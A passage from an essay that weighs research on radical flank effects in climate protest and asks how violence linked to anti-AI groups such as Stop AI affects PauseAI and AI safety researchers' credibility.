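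In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a protest by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The team surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), although an early report from the team gave slightly different figures. That rise is equivalent to about 47 of the people surveyed. The fund gives money to climate protesters, so it has a reason to favor the result.

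The researchers found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But they had no comparison group that missed the protest, and the UN climate summit took place that same month. Someone who started following climate news because of the summit would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might also have warmed to Friends of the Earth. Brent Simpson also co-authored this study, so it is not fully independent of the experiments.

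A much larger experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French people, who read about one of four protests or none. From mildest to most extreme, the protests were a peaceful march, occupying an office building, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group behind it, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. A moderate climate group did not benefit from the extreme protests. If people were divided equally, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 almost every time.

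Smaller studies don't resolve the conflict. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments, with 485 and 455 people, on a university catering campaign and American opposition to fracking. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research by Nylund and colleagues on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests put people off the activists, but the team found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. Samples of that size could easily miss a small loss of support.

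The most consistent finding is that radical tactics make the group using them less popular. Moderates may gain slightly or not at all, and the French result suggests that the cause itself can suffer. None of these studies tested anything as serious as an attempt to kill someone, which would be wrong even if it helped moderates.

There doesn't seem to be an equivalent experiment on AI protests. Social Change Lab, which ran the trial of messages about AI harms, also published a report in 2025 on the AI safety movement. According to Transformer, the report described most advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" and argued that social movements could put useful pressure on companies and governments. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told the magazine that a radical wing can raise the profile of an issue for everyone, but that violence can bring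 a whole movement down.

Her positive example was Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but, by Social Change Lab's account, made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won policy changes. That benefit came from attention, which AI campaigners need less because AI is already in the news every day. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* also discloses a possible bias, since the group's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund.

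### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

A moderate group looks better by comparison with a radical one only if people know the two are separate. The participants in Simpson's experiments knew this because they read about the groups separately. People in Britain had also known Friends of the Earth for decades before Just Stop Oil appeared in 2022.

The animal rights experiment allows a rough estimate of how much confusion between the groups would cancel the moderates' gain. Radical tactics reduced support for the radicals by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. If everyone who confused the groups also lowered their support for the moderates by 0.95 points, the moderates would break even with about 20% of people confused (0.8 × 0.24 ≈ 0.2 × 0.95) and lose support if more were. The threshold may be higher because many people would be only partly confused, but moderates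 can lose much more support from each person who confuses the groups than they gain from each person who distinguishes them.

People are likely to confuse PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names sound like two slogans from the same campaign. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and the suspect in the Altman attack had joined both groups' online forums. In March 2026 Stop AI took part in a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race, and Elmore spoke at a protest of that name the same month, as Transformer notes. Speaking at an event doesn't mean working with everyone who attends, but most passersby would miss the distinction.

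A hostile commentator can also connect the attack to researchers in a few steps. The suspect posted on PauseAI's server, and PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which organised letters signed by Bengio and Russell. None of these links is evidence that any researcher did anything wrong.

News outlets often covered the groups together. Goldman's article explained the differences between PauseAI and Stop AI carefully, but introduced them as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". Even Transformer, which specialises in AI policy, had to amend its guide after the lockdown to clarify that not all of the groups opposed every form of AI. Commentary on Techdirt linked the threat against OpenAI to "doomer" rhetoric in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that, after the firebombing, some Silicon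 Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, resisted the comparison. He told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

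Coverage doesn't show what people concluded from it. Measuring that would require polling people about PauseAI or AI researchers before and after one of these events, and no such comparison seems to be available. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 72% of British people would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. That poll came before the lockdown and had no questions about campaigners.

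PauseAI UK attracted tens of thousands of sign-ups in September 2026, five months after the attack. So it did not stop the movement from growing, though the people who signed up were probably among the least likely to hold the attack against PauseAI.

The effect on researchers' credibility is even less clear. The flank experiments measured support for campaign groups, and the climate studies described earlier were about scientists who had themselves protested. Neither tested whether a stranger's violence makes people trust a scientist less for having warned of the same danger. Researchers have some protection because the public knows them by their jobs as well as their cause, so a professor who signed a one-sentence statement is harder to confuse with Stop AI than PauseAI is.

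### Keeping a distance, or making use of a radical wing

Some people in AI safety think researchers should avoid all activism. Leicht warned before either incident that a popular movement would put reasonable organisations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". Others object even to lawful protest, because signs and chants remind people of activists who block roads or attack paintings. On this view, PauseAI can reduce public trust in AI safety even if it follows every rule.

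The lockdown and the attack support part of this argument. PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders and vetted its own signs, but it still had to spend days explaining its connection to a suspect it barely knew. A research institute with no public server would have had less to explain. Larger movements also have less control over who joins. If officials listen to researchers because they seem careful and impartial, even a small loss of credibility could outweigh the benefit of a few extra marchers.

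But avoiding protests doesn't give researchers much protection. Weiss-Blatt blamed Yudkowsky's warnings for driving people to extreme action, although he does not run a protest group and Stop AI had attacked him. Anyone who says publicly that AI may kill everyone can expect the same accusation. Complete distance also does harm, because campaigners who lose contact with scientists lose the people best able to correct them, as Extinction Rebellion's exaggerated death tolls showed.

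The opposite view is that moderates benefit from having radicals around. Kirchner said in a 2024 press release that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public. If so, Stop AI could make a pause seem like the sensible option to companies and officials too. PauseAI US hopes its demand for a treaty will similarly make more modest safety measures seem sensible.

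Simpson's results give PauseAI US little support, because radical demands alone barely changed how people saw the moderates. The experiments lasted minutes and measured support for groups, so they can't rule out that a demand becomes familiar to politicians over several years. The results give Stop AI's blockades some support, but only if people distinguish Stop AI from PauseAI. The French experiment found no benefit.

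Stop AI is also an odd radical wing. Émile Torres, one of its most prominent supporters, is a leading critic of AI safety and effective altruism. Stop AI's attacks on Bengio and Yudkowsky should make it obvious that the two men are not its allies, which might help them look moderate, but few people outside the field will have heard about them. Most people are far more likely to have seen headlines about the lockdown.

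Researchers can check a lawful group's factual claims without endorsing its tactics, as climate scientists did for the school strikers, and refuse to work with anyone who excuses violence. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The center could have avoided the embarrassment by checking his past remarks before hiring him.
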